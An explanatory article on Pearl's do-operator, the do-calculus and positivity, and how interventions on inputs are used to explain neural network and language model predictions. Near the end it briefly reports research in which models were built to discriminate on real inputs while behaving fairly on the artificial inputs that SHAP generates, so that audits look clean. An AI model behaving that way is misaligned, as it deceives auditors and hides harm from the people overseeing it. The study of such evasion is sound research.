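# Pearl's do-operator and neural network predictions: the limits of intervening on inputs

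## Causal models, the do-operator and the do-calculus

The do-operator is a mathematical notation for intervention. The expression do(X = x) means setting a variable X to the value x, as opposed to observing that X has that value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the operator in the 1990s as part of a theory of cause and effect. Epidemiologists, economists and other scientists use the theory to work out what an action would do when they only have data on what happened without it.

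Machine learning researchers have also used the theory to find out what in an input caused a neural network's prediction. Usually they change part of the input, run the network again and compare the two outputs. With a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, the changed text is often unlike anything in the training data, and researchers disagree about what the new output then shows. Much of the disagreement stems from the conditions under which Pearl's theory supports a causal conclusion, which are not specific to neural networks.

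### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from its direct causes and an independent noise term. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gave every variable an equation of the form

X_i = f_i(pa_i, U_i)

where pa_i (the "parents") are the direct causes of X_i, and the noise term U_i stands for everything else that affects X_i and that the investigator has left out. If some omitted factor affects two variables at once, the noise terms are no longer independent, and Pearl's remedy is to put that factor into the model as an unobserved variable of its own. The equals sign works in one direction. It means "is determined by", much as in a line of computer code.

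The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and, in the basic theory, no loops. It shows which variables enter each function, but not what the functions are. Its substantive assumptions are in the missing arrows, since each one rules out a direct effect of one variable on another.

Take an invented example. Half of all film reviews concern horror films and half concern comedies; call the genre Z. Let X be 1 if the review contains the word "terrifying" and 0 if it does not, and let Y be 1 if a reader takes the review as favourable. Genre affects the word, since horror reviewers use it far more often. Genre also affects the reader, for whom "terrifying" is praise in a horror review and usually a complaint in a comedy review. The graph has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y, and the equations are

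Z = f_Z(U_Z)
X = f_X(Z, U_X)
Y = f_Y(X, Z, U_Y)

Let U_X and U_Y be random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The word appears in a horror review when U_X is below 0.8, and in a comedy review when U_X is below 0.1. The reader is favourable when U_Y is below the figure in the last column of this table.

| Genre | Contains "terrifying" | Share of all reviews | Chance of a favourable reading |
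| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horror | Yes | 0.40 | 0.7 |
| Horror | No | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Comedy | Yes | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Comedy | No | 0.45 | 0.6 |

### Observing a word and setting it

Suppose someone collects the reviews that contain "terrifying". They make up 0.45 of the total, and eight in nine of them concern horror films. The favourable share among them is

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = (0.40 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3) / 0.45 ≈ 0.66

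Now suppose instead that an editor puts the word into every review, whatever the film. In the model this action deletes the equation for X, puts the constant X = 1 in its place and leaves the other equations alone. (In the 1995 paper Pearl wrote "set" for this operation; "do" is now the usual notation.) Genre no longer influences the word, so the arrow from Z to X disappears, and half the reviews still concern comedies:

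P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50

The gap between 0.66 and 0.50 is due to genre. The word's presence is evidence that the film is a horror film if a reviewer chose the word, but not if the editor inserted it.

The joint distribution of the three variables is the product P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z), and do(X = x) removes the middle factor and keeps the other two. Keeping those two requires a substantive assumption, which Pearl makes by treating the equations as standing for autonomous mechanisms, so that replacing one does not disturb the others.

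The two quantities can even lead to opposite conclusions. Reviews without the word get a favourable reading 58% of the time, less often than reviews with it. Yet removing the word from every review would give 55% and inserting it in every review gives 50%, so on average the word lowers the rate. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) works through a medical example with the same reversal. In its invented population, physicians prescribe a drug mostly to patients with hypertension, which occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. About 74% of the patients who took the drug survive, against 32% of those who did not. Survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did.

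### The back-door adjustment

Anyone who knows the functions can do these calculations directly, but researchers usually have only data and a graph that they are willing to defend. These are enough to determine a causal quantity if it is identifiable. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines a causal quantity as identifiable if any two models that satisfy the same assumptions and produce the same observed distribution also give the same value for that quantity.

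Pearl's 1995 paper opens with a typical example of confounding. Soil fumigants may raise oat yields by killing eelworms, but farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate, and their choice depends on last year's eelworm population. That population is also linked to this year's yields in other ways, so simply comparing treated and untreated plots mixes the fumigant's effect with the eelworms'.

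Pearl's solution relies on d-separation, a test for reading independence off a graph. A path between two variables is any chain of arrows connecting them, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables S blocks a path if the path runs through a member of S where the arrows do not meet head to head. S also blocks a path containing a head-to-head meeting (→ V ←) if neither V nor any effect of V is in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given S.

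A back-door path from X to Y is one that begins with an arrow into X, such as X ← Z → Y in the film example. A set Z meets the back-door criterion if it contains no effect of X and blocks every back-door path. In that case

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

This is the back-door adjustment formula. It averages the outcome at X = x within each group, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. Plain observation averages the same within-group figures but uses the weights P(z | x), the groups' shares among cases where X equals x. In the film example, the weights are 8/9 and 1/9 for observing X, and 1/2 and 1/2 for setting it. A researcher with records of genre, word and reading could therefore calculate the result of setting X, 0.50, without inserting any words.

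### The three rules

Sometimes the data contain no suitable Z. For the general case, Pearl gave three rules, called the do-calculus, for rewriting an expression that contains do() until no do() remains and it can be computed from observed data. In the rules below, T is the variable or variables to observe or set, and W is anything else one has observed.

1. P(y | do(x), t, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate T from Y in the graph without the arrows into X. After setting X, one may drop an observation that carries no further information about Y.
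2. P(y | do(x), do(t), w) = P(y | do(x), t, w), if X and W d-separate T from Y in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows out of T. Setting T and observing T come to the same thing when only T's own effects connect it with Y.
3. P(y | do(x), do(t), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate T from Y in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows into those members of T that are not direct or indirect causes of W (judged after deleting the arrows into X). One may leave out an action that has no way of affecting Y.

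The back-door formula for the film example follows from Rules 2 and 3. Splitting by genre gives P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)). Rule 2 turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | x, z), because once the arrow out of X is removed, the only path between word and reader runs through genre, and holding genre fixed blocks it. Rule 3 turns P(z | do(x)) into P(z), because putting a word into a review does not change the film's genre.

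To illustrate Rule 1, suppose some magazines forbid the word "terrifying" except in horror reviews. Among reviews that contain the word, knowing the magazine's house style then helps predict the genre and therefore the reader's verdict. If an editor inserts the word into every review, house style no longer helps, and Rule 1 allows us to drop it from the variables we condition on.

The rules also reach cases where the common cause is unobserved. Pearl's example is smoking and lung cancer, with a hypothetical gene that causes both a craving for nicotine and the cancer. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene has no effect on tar except by way of smoking, then the rules yield a formula in smoking, tar and cancer alone:

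P(y | do(x)) = Σ_t P(t | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, t) P(x′)

Here t is the amount of tar, and x′ runs over all values of smoking. We can use the formula without measuring the gene, but we have to make a strong assumption about how smoking causes harm. We usually cannot test such assumptions with the data, which Pearl names as the basic limitation of the method.

In 1995, Pearl did not know whether the three rules of the do-calculus were enough to derive every identifiable effect. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2006) proved that they are, and Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved it independently. Therefore, if no sequence of steps removes the do(), the graph and the observed distribution do not determine the effect.

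The classical completeness result for the do-calculus assumes that the researcher has the full joint distribution of the observed variables. The result still holds under that assumption, but Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) showed in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* that completeness fails when the researcher has only partial tables. In their graph of four observed variables, three two-variable tables together determine a fourth, yet the do-calculus cannot derive it. Computing it requires solving linear equations that may have infinitely many solutions, all of which give the same answer. The do-calculus and ordinary probability use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and Kivva and colleagues proved that no single formula of that kind works for every model.

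### When the data contain no such case

If one number in the film example were different, so that "terrifying" never occurred in a comedy review, the back-door formula would still require the favourable share among comedy reviews containing the word. There would be no such reviews, so this share, q, would be unknown. The answer to the do-question would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × q, which could be anything from 0.35 to 0.85. Two SCMs that differ only in q generate the same data, so collecting more reviews would not narrow this range.

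The condition that fails here is positivity, which requires every combination of values in the causal question to occur in the data with nonzero probability. Pearl built it into his 1995 definition of identifiability, which covers only "positive" distributions, but even specialists can overlook it. Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem*, found that a well-known earlier algorithm for identifying causal effects had left it out. They built two models with the same graph and the same observed distribution, in which two variables always take equal values, and considered setting one of these variables to 0 and the other to 1. The effect counts as identifiable under the do-calculus, but the probability that the two outcome variables are equal is 4/9 in one model and 5/9 in the other.

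Shpitser and Pearl proved that the rules are sound even if some combinations of the variables never occur, as long as the value being set has nonzero probability given the observed direct causes of its variable. The altered film example violates even this weaker condition, because the probability of "terrifying" given comedy is zero. According to *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026), nobody has yet worked out exactly which positivity conditions are necessary.

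Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish deterministic failures, where a combination of treatment and background variables cannot occur, from stochastic ones, where it can occur but is missing from the sample by chance. A larger sample can fix only the stochastic kind. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) states the positivity condition for treatment and background variables jointly. "Terrifying" may be a common word and comedy a common genre, for example, but the two may never appear together. The same paper notes that adjusting for more background variables may remove more confounding but makes positivity harder to satisfy. When there are many background variables, listing every group in which some treatment never occurs may also be difficult in practice, as *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the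 causal effects of surgery* (2025) acknowledges. Positivity is especially hard to satisfy for text, because almost every long passage is a combination of words that has never occurred before.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) presents an example in which physicians give one treatment to all patients above a certain age and another to everyone younger. None of the older patients recover, so their treatment has a recorded success rate of zero. Yet it is the better treatment, and would cure 40% of the population if everyone received it. The records are misleading because all the patients it would cure are young, and no young patient received it.

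A model trained on such data still returns a number for the missing case. Suppose one trains a logistic regression, a simple relative of a neural network, to predict the reader's verdict from genre and word after "terrifying" has vanished from comedy reviews. The regression learns one weight for the word and one for the genre, adds them and converts the sum into a probability. Among horror reviews in the training data, the word goes with more favourable readings. Among reviews without the word, comedy goes with slightly more favourable readings than horror. Adding the two effects gives 0.78 for a comedy review that contains "terrifying". If the true figure is still 0.3, using 0.78 in the back-door formula turns the correct 0.50 into 0.74. A larger network could fit the three observed groups just as well and return almost any other number for the fourth. Because the training data contain no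 reviews of that kind, the number would depend on the network's architecture, starting weights and training procedure.

For this model, the comedy review with "terrifying" is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those in its training data. Training therefore did little to determine the model's response to it. Positivity is a condition on data, and where the data violate it, the corresponding inputs are out-of-distribution for a model trained on them. It is easy to confuse how readers would judge such a review with what the network outputs for it. The data cannot settle the first question, but anyone can answer the second by running the network. Some researchers go further and treat the network itself as an SCM whose functions are all known.

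### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, association, concerns how likely Y is given the observation X = x, written P(y | x). The second, intervention, concerns how likely Y would be if one set X to x, written P(y | do(x)). The third, the counterfactual level, concerns what would have happened in a particular past case if one variable had been different and the noise terms had stayed the same.

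Suppose one comedy review from the original example contains "terrifying", and its reader took it as unfavourable. Would the same reader have taken it as favourable without that word? Pearl answers such questions in three steps.

- Abduction: use what happened to narrow down the noise terms. With the word present, a comedy reader is favourable when U_Y is below 0.3. This one was not, so U_Y lies somewhere between 0.3 and 1.
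- Action: replace the equation for X with X = 0.
- Prediction: compute Y from the altered model and the narrowed noise. Without the word the threshold is 0.6, so the reader would have been favourable if U_Y lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The chance of that is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43.

Removing the word from comedy reviews in general gives a favourable reading 60% of the time. The figure is lower for this reader because we already know from the verdict that they are somewhat hard to please.

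The 0.43 depends on the exact form of the function f_Y, and no experiment on these variables could confirm it. Suppose that, without the word, comedy readers are favourable when U_Y is above 0.4 instead of below 0.6. The favourable share is 60% either way, and every observation and intervention gives the same result, but the counterfactual rises to 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. One can therefore compute counterfactuals only from the functions or their known properties, as the short note *3 layer causal hierarchy* explains.

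Bareinboim and colleagues proved that in almost every SCM (all but a set of measure zero), complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. Their drug example shows how much the answers at different levels can differ even when the model is fully known. If everyone took the drug, 25% of the population would survive, but of the patients who went untreated and died, only about 2% would have survived had they taken it.

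"Edited input" is a safer term than "counterfactual input", which machine-learning papers often use for any altered input. Swapping a word in a text and rerunning the model is an intervention. It answers a counterfactual question in Pearl's sense only if everything else about the original case, including the noise terms, stays the same.

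## The view that any input may be set, because the network is its own causal model

A trained neural network is a set of equations in which each unit computes its value from the units that feed into it. Drawing an arrow for every connection therefore gives a structural causal model whose functions are known. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of what happens in language models when researchers disable parts of them, equates the graph of the computation with the causal graph. On this view, a researcher may set any input to any value, because the equations determine the output for every possible input, including inputs unlike the training data.

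*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes out the model for a small network:

H₁ = f₁(X)
H₂ = f₂(H₁)
Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the values in two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and Y is the prediction. The network adds no randomness, so the same input and intervention always produce the same output.

In most sciences the functions are unknown, so researchers use the do-calculus to derive expressions that, as *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) points out, they can estimate with standard supervised learning. A network's functions are known, so researchers can set the input and run the network instead. Interventions normally test whether one variable affects another at all, but according to *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), such tests on single neurons in a network only reproduce the architecture, which is already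 known. The remaining questions are how large the effects are and how to summarise them.

The positivity assumption is also unnecessary, because a network returns a value even for input combinations that never occur in the data. In the film example, the logistic regression gives an average of 0.74 after an editor puts "terrifying" into every review. That number is exact as the regression's output under this intervention, although it is a badly wrong estimate of what readers would think.

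Sometimes the inputs that need explaining are unfamiliar ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, start from image classifiers that fail badly after changes to an image that look minor to a person. To understand such a failure, we need to know which features were decisive for the deliberately altered image. A rule that allowed only natural-looking inputs might exclude that image.

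The view is narrow. *The Hydra Effect* explicitly does not claim that networks form causal models of their training data or learn to reason about causes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that a computation counts as a causal model only after someone has decided what its variables are and what it means to set them. In a Turing machine, for instance, the variables can be the cells of the tape, and an intervention holds a cell at some symbol and blocks any rewriting. In a language model, the natural choice is the tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes, and an experimenter can overwrite any of them. But "the reviewer's opinion of the film" is not a variable in this model, and the network's equations do not define what setting it would mean.

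### Setting a whole prompt and setting part of one

Let X be the entire prompt given to a language model, and Y its reply. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change. People choose prompts for all sorts of reasons, but those reasons can affect the reply only by way of the prompt, and the random numbers used in writing the reply do not depend on the prompt. There is then no back-door path from X to Y, and Rule 2 of the do-calculus gives

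P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x)

Replies to a prompt x have the same distribution whether they come from a log of users who happened to type x or from an experiment in which a researcher types x. The two distributions still differ in meaning, because one is observational and the other interventional. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes their equality as a collapse of Pearl's hierarchy, which is possible because the prompt is the only variable in the model without a cause of its own. Beckers also includes the counterfactual level in the collapse, which is more controversial.

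X has to be everything the model receives. If a company adds hidden instructions that vary with the user's country, then country affects both what users type and the hidden instructions, so the equation no longer holds if X is only the visible prompt.

The same thing happens when a researcher fixes only some of the words. Suppose every prompt states the film's genre on one line and then gives a review, and a network has learned the original table of readers' verdicts perfectly. Its output then averages 0.66 over the prompts that already contain "terrifying", and 0.50 if someone inserts the word into every prompt. These figures are the same as for human readers, even though the network's function is fully known.

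The equality for whole prompts holds only for the frozen network. *A Tale of Two Structures* (2025) distinguishes between continuing a prompt as people usually continue such text and continuing it as they would if someone had forced every conversation to begin that way. The equality does not settle which of these a model should do.

### The average effect of one input

Setting part of an input leaves open what to do about the rest. One can leave it as it was in the case at hand, edit a single feature and run the network again. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, call the resulting change in output an individual causal effect. Their own method averages over the rest instead. They define the average causal effect of setting input x_i to the value α as

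ACE = E[y | do(x_i = α)] − baseline

where E stands for an average. In principle one computes the first term by fixing input i at α, drawing the other inputs from the data, running the network on each combination and averaging the outputs. The baseline is this same quantity averaged over all the values that x_i can take, each counted as equally likely. A positive score means that α pushes the output above what a typical setting of that input would produce.

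Averaging makes a feature's score independent of the values the other features take in any particular case, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues count as an advantage. They consider the function y = ab and compare two inputs, (3, 5) and (3, 100). Integrated gradients, a rival method, adds up the network's sensitivity along a path from a reference input to the actual one. With (2, 2) as the reference, it scores a at about 3.5 in the first case and 51 in the second, although a is 3 in both. They call this misleading, which is debatable, because raising a by one adds 5 to the product in the first case and 100 in the second. Someone who wants to know why the network gave this particular output may well want a score that reflects that difference.

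The calculation depends on an assumption about the inputs, namely that none of them causes another, though hidden factors may influence several at once. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, but a person who paints over one of them does not thereby change the next. Setting x_i then leaves the distribution of every other input as it was:

P(x_j | do(x_i = α)) = P(x_j)

This view is hard to fault for the input layer of an ordinary network, where no input unit connects to another, but the things the inputs describe often affect one another. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, give the example of predicting income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Status affects education, which affects job role, but setting status in an ordinary network leaves education unchanged, so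 any effect of status through education is necessarily zero. An explanation of such a network therefore cannot include these indirect effects. To obtain them, Reddy and colleagues had to build a different network, with extra connections among the inputs that follow a causal graph supplied from outside.

Exact averaging is slow, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate the network near the average input μ by a quadratic function:

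E[y | do(x_i = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(H C)

Here μ is the vector of input means, except that x_i is set to α. H is the matrix of the network's second derivatives at μ, C is the covariance matrix of the inputs with the entries for x_i set to zero, and Tr sums the diagonal of the product. On a network for recognising handwritten digits, an efficient version of the formula took 0.04 seconds per calculation, while the exact version took 3.04. But the formula uses only the network's behaviour around μ, and the average of many digit images is a grey blur that doesn't look like a handwritten digit.

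One of their experiments shows that the method measures how the network uses an input, which can differ from the input's role in the data. They generated sequences in which only the first three numbers determined the correct label, and trained a small network that reached 98.94% accuracy. Their method gave the third number a score of zero, while integrated gradients gave it 0.2. Zero was the right score for the network, even though the third number helped determine the label, because the network had reached its accuracy without using that number. They tested this by replacing each of the three numbers in turn with random noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first changed the prediction 1,956 times, replacing the second changed it 9 times, and replacing the third never changed it.

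The check supports the other two scores less well. In the example that Chattopadhyay and colleagues display, the second number scores 0.72 and the first only 0.48, although replacing the second hardly ever changed a prediction. The scores and counts are not directly comparable, because the scores come from one example and the counts from a million, and the replacement noise covered a narrow range. Still, a feature can evidently have a large average effect on the output without often deciding the label.

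The assumption about inputs fails when a network receives its own outputs as later inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues met this problem with a network that predicts a flight's course one step at a time. Changing a value at one step changes the predictions that the network receives later, so the distribution of the later inputs shifts. They therefore set the value in every training flight, let the network simulate the rest of the flight, and computed the averages from those simulations. Language models always receive their own outputs as inputs when they write. Editing a word in the prompt may change the first word of the reply, which is then part of the input for the second. A researcher who keeps the old reply and measures its probability under the edited prompt will therefore get a different quantity from one who lets the model write a new reply.

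### Features of a person and numbers in a computer

Chattopadhyay and colleagues score one input at a time. Another common approach uses the Shapley value from game theory to divide a single prediction among all the features at once. It starts with no features known and adds them one by one. The score for feature j is the change in the expected output when j is added, averaged over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

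The difficulty is in "no features known", because a network cannot run on half an input. Let T be the set of features added so far, x_T their values in the case to explain, and X_R the remaining features. There are two obvious ways to fill in the remainder:

conditional: v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_R) | X_T = x_T]
marginal: v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_R)]

The conditional version draws the missing features from cases that share the known values, while the marginal version draws them from all cases. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee, whose software package SHAP made Shapley values popular in machine learning, defined their scores with the conditional version but computed the marginal version as an approximation. Others then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that these improvements were a mistake because the marginal version was the correct quantity.

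Their argument distinguishes a loan applicant's actual age from the number in the age field of the bank's program. The two usually match because the actual age determines the number. An intervention on the program overwrites the number without changing the applicant's age, so it cuts only the arrow from the actual age to the field. We do not need to know how income and age are related among applicants. The only causal knowledge required is that the numbers in the fields cause the program's output.

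The marginal version then follows from the back-door adjustment. Every back-door path from a field in T to the output runs back to the real applicant, across to some other real feature, and forward through that feature's field. The remaining fields block all these paths, and none of them is an effect of the fields in T. So

E[Y | do(x_T)] = Σ E[Y | x_T, x_R] P(x_R)
= Σ f(x_T, x_R) P(x_R)
= E[f(x_T, X_R)]

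with the sums running over all values of the remaining features. The second line is the step that would be unavailable for human readers. If x_T and x_R never occur together, the data cannot supply E[Y | x_T, x_R], whereas f has a value there like everywhere else.

### A feature that the function ignores

Janzing and colleagues show what goes wrong with the conditional version using the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which does not depend on its second input. In the data, the two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the expected outputs are as follows.

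| Features known | Conditional | Marginal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The features can be added in two orders. Under the conditional version, x₂ contributes 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 when it comes first and 1 − 1 = 0 when it comes second, for an average of 1/4. Under the marginal version, it contributes 0 in both orders. The conditional version therefore credits x₂, which the function never uses, only because knowing x₂ reveals x₁.

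This argument is less decisive than it looks, as the marginal version's value of 1/2 in the third row shows. That value comes from holding x₂ at 1, letting x₁ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and averaging f(0, 1) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 1. But the input (0, 1) never occurs, and we know the function's value there only because someone wrote the function down.

A trained network is in a different position. Suppose that a network learned from these data and outputs 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), as it should. Call its outputs at the two missing inputs a = f(0, 1) and b = f(1, 0). Working through the same steps, the marginal score of x₂ at (1, 1) is

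(1 + a − b) / 4

The function x₁ has a = 0 and b = 1, which gives a marginal score of 0. The function x₂ has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives 1/2, and the product x₁x₂ gives 1/4. All three fit the data perfectly. The conditional score is 1/4 for each, so it doesn't distinguish three different algorithms, and someone who wants to know how the algorithm works will rightly find it unsatisfactory. The marginal score does distinguish them, but only by their outputs on inputs that never occur. Critics of out-of-distribution edits dispute whether those outputs show anything about how the network handles ordinary inputs.

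Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests, all on linear functions. They took the true contribution of feature j to be α_j(x_j − E[X_j]), its coefficient times its distance from its mean. One set of tests used three or ten features that followed a joint normal distribution, and some coefficients were zero. Another used smartphone motion data, with 10,299 records of 561 features each. They repeatedly picked four of these features at random and fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three. The marginal scores came closer to the true contributions throughout, and were most precise for features with a coefficient of zero.

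These results are weaker evidence than they appear. For a linear function, the marginal Shapley value is exactly α_j(x_j − E[X_j]), so the marginal method could miss the target only through sampling error. The tests show that the two versions can differ noticeably on real data, but not which definition is right, because the choice of target had already settled that. Linear functions also don't raise the problem of missing inputs, because they continue in a straight line beyond the data.

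In a later defence, *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) argues that the conditional version treats correlation as causation in both directions at once. Fixing x₁ shifts the distribution of x₂ as if x₁ caused x₂, and fixing x₂ does the reverse. With two features, the result equals the average of the Causal Shapley values from two opposite causal graphs, where Causal Shapley values are scores that use assumptions about real-world causes.

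Rozenfeld concedes that the marginal version can require impossible inputs, such as a person under 16 with a driving licence, but regards this as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation that can often be at least partly fixed. That seems too optimistic where features are strongly related. In the example above, whether the score is 0 or 1/2 depends only on a and b, and more data of the same kind would never determine them. Rozenfeld reports that other researchers would choose by purpose, using the marginal version to explain a model and the conditional version to study relationships in the data.

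### When the output is sampled

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so their output is not the fixed function of the input assumed so far. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the preceding text, and a separate procedure, the sampler, draws one. The network is still a known function, but the sampler's random numbers act as Pearl's noise terms.

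Suppose that a model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 to one prompt and with probability 0.5 to another. Someone gave it the first prompt and it answered "yes". What would it have answered to the second? If this means what the model does when given the second prompt, one runs it again, and the chance of "yes" is 0.50. If it is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, the noise has to stay as it was on that occasion, and then the answer depends on how the sampler turns noise into words. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, point out that these details are irrelevant to questions about observing and intervening, which depend only on the probabilities. (They are also irrelevant at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model always takes the most probable token. Editing the prompt and running the model again then gives the counterfactual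 too.)

Ravfogel and colleagues and, independently, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, chose the same sampler, known as Gumbel-max. It draws a separate random number U_t for every token t in the vocabulary and picks the token with the largest value of

log p_t + U_t

where p_t is the probability that the network assigned to t. If the random numbers follow a particular bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, each token wins with exactly its probability p_t.

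With two possible answers, the model outputs "yes" if U_no − U_yes is less than log(p_yes / p_no). For the first prompt this limit is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and the difference is below it with probability 0.6. For the second prompt the limit is log(0.5/0.5) = 0, and the difference is below it with probability 0.5. The model output "yes" for the first prompt, so the difference was below 0.41. The probability that it was also below 0 is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

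Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step, so they don't have to infer the noise. They then change the prompt or some of the earlier words and regenerate the rest of the text with the same random numbers, which gives one definite answer. Ravfogel and colleagues start from a finished text and work backwards. For each word, they draw a set of random numbers that would have produced that word, then reuse these numbers in the altered model. In their experiments, they altered the model's internals and kept the prompt the same. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) has since adapted the backward method to generate alternative versions of students' writing.

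Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed the name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model generate the rest again. With fresh random numbers, the new story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original random numbers, it stayed the same for some sentences but ended differently, so even an apparently irrelevant name had shifted the model's probabilities. They repeated the comparison on 2,000 questions from real users, changing one token at a time in the answers of two models, and found that reusing the random numbers kept the new text closer to the old.

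They also had the models invent census records and then changed each person's sex. In Llama's records, women and men had the same median income. Yet most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. Using the same noise for both versions of a person is convenient because it removes much of the random variation between them. It does not change the average effect, which one could also estimate from enough fresh runs.

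The figure of 0.83 depends on the choice of sampler. Another sampler could draw a single number between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" to the first prompt if the number is below 0.6, and to the second if it is above 0.5. This gives the right probability for each prompt, but after a "yes" to the first, the chance of a "yes" to the second is only 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. Other samplers can give anything between 0.17 and 0.83, and no experiment on the model's outputs could provide evidence for one sampler over another.

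Chatzi and colleagues justify their choice by a property called counterfactual stability. Another outcome may replace the observed one only if the change multiplies its probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the observed outcome's. If "A" had probability 0.6 and came up, and the change raises that probability to 0.7 while lowering that of "B", the outcome must remain "A". They acknowledge that this property does not suit every application. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method always makes the observed token more likely than it would be in a fresh run.

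Beckers objects that the Gumbel-max method fits neither of two sensible ways of regarding a language model. The first treats the sampler literally, as a deterministic program that gets its apparent randomness from something like the time of day. The questions "what if the prompt had been different?" and "what if the prompt had been different and it had been Wednesday?" then have unrelated answers, which makes those answers useless. The second treats the sampler as its designers intend, as making a genuinely random draw. There is then no hidden noise to hold fixed, and the model's answer to one prompt carries no information about what it would have answered to another. The counterfactual probability is the probability in a fresh run, 0.50. On this account, counterfactual stability is a bias that researchers may add for a purpose. Beckers considers it unhelpful for explanation, where the aim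 is to find small changes to the prompt that greatly change the output.

Beckers's final definition allows for such a bias. It takes the fresh-run probabilities, removes the outcomes that the chosen bias rules out, and rescales the rest. In the example, the probability of "yes" changes by a factor of 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 and that of "no" by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. Since "no" has gained relative to "yes", stability permits both answers, so the definition gives 0.50 with or without the stability requirement. The Gumbel-max method gives 0.83, which must come from something beyond stability, and Beckers objects to it for this reason. The same problem appears in a three-way example where the observed outcome becomes impossible and the other two have fresh-run probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. Stability rules out neither of them, but Gumbel-max gives 0.35 and 0.65.

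However, the stable version of Beckers's definition has its own drawback. If the model had answered "no" to the first prompt, stability would rule out "yes" to the second, so the definition would give "no" with certainty. The model answers "yes" to the first prompt 60% of the time, so the definition implies a "yes" to the second in 0.6 × 0.50 = 30% of cases, but the model answers "yes" to it 50% of the time. Both Gumbel-max (0.6 × 0.83) and the version without the bias recover the 50%.

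A researcher seldom needs to settle this dispute to find out what in a prompt caused an answer. The researcher only needs to know that the edit lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.5, and all the methods give that result.

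## The view that edited inputs must resemble what the model was trained on

Critics of out-of-distribution edits argue that a network's response to such an edit measures how it extrapolates rather than what it has learned. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, the marginal Shapley value of x₂ depended on the network's outputs at two inputs that never occur. These critics consider such a score a poor explanation of a prediction at (1, 1). They want experimenters either to choose edited inputs that resemble the training data or to change the training so that it covers edited inputs.

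### Problems with both kinds of Shapley value

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe the choice between the marginal and conditional versions as a catch-22. Their example for the marginal version is a network with three input features, where the third is always the product of the first two. To find the value of knowing the first two, the marginal version holds them at, say, 2 and 3, and draws the third from other cases. The third should be 6, but the drawn value will almost certainly be different. The network then processes a combination that breaks a rule that held throughout its training, and its output is used to help explain an ordinary case.

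Developers can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Dylan Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on a protected feature when given real inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP generates. SHAP's explanations then make the models look fair.

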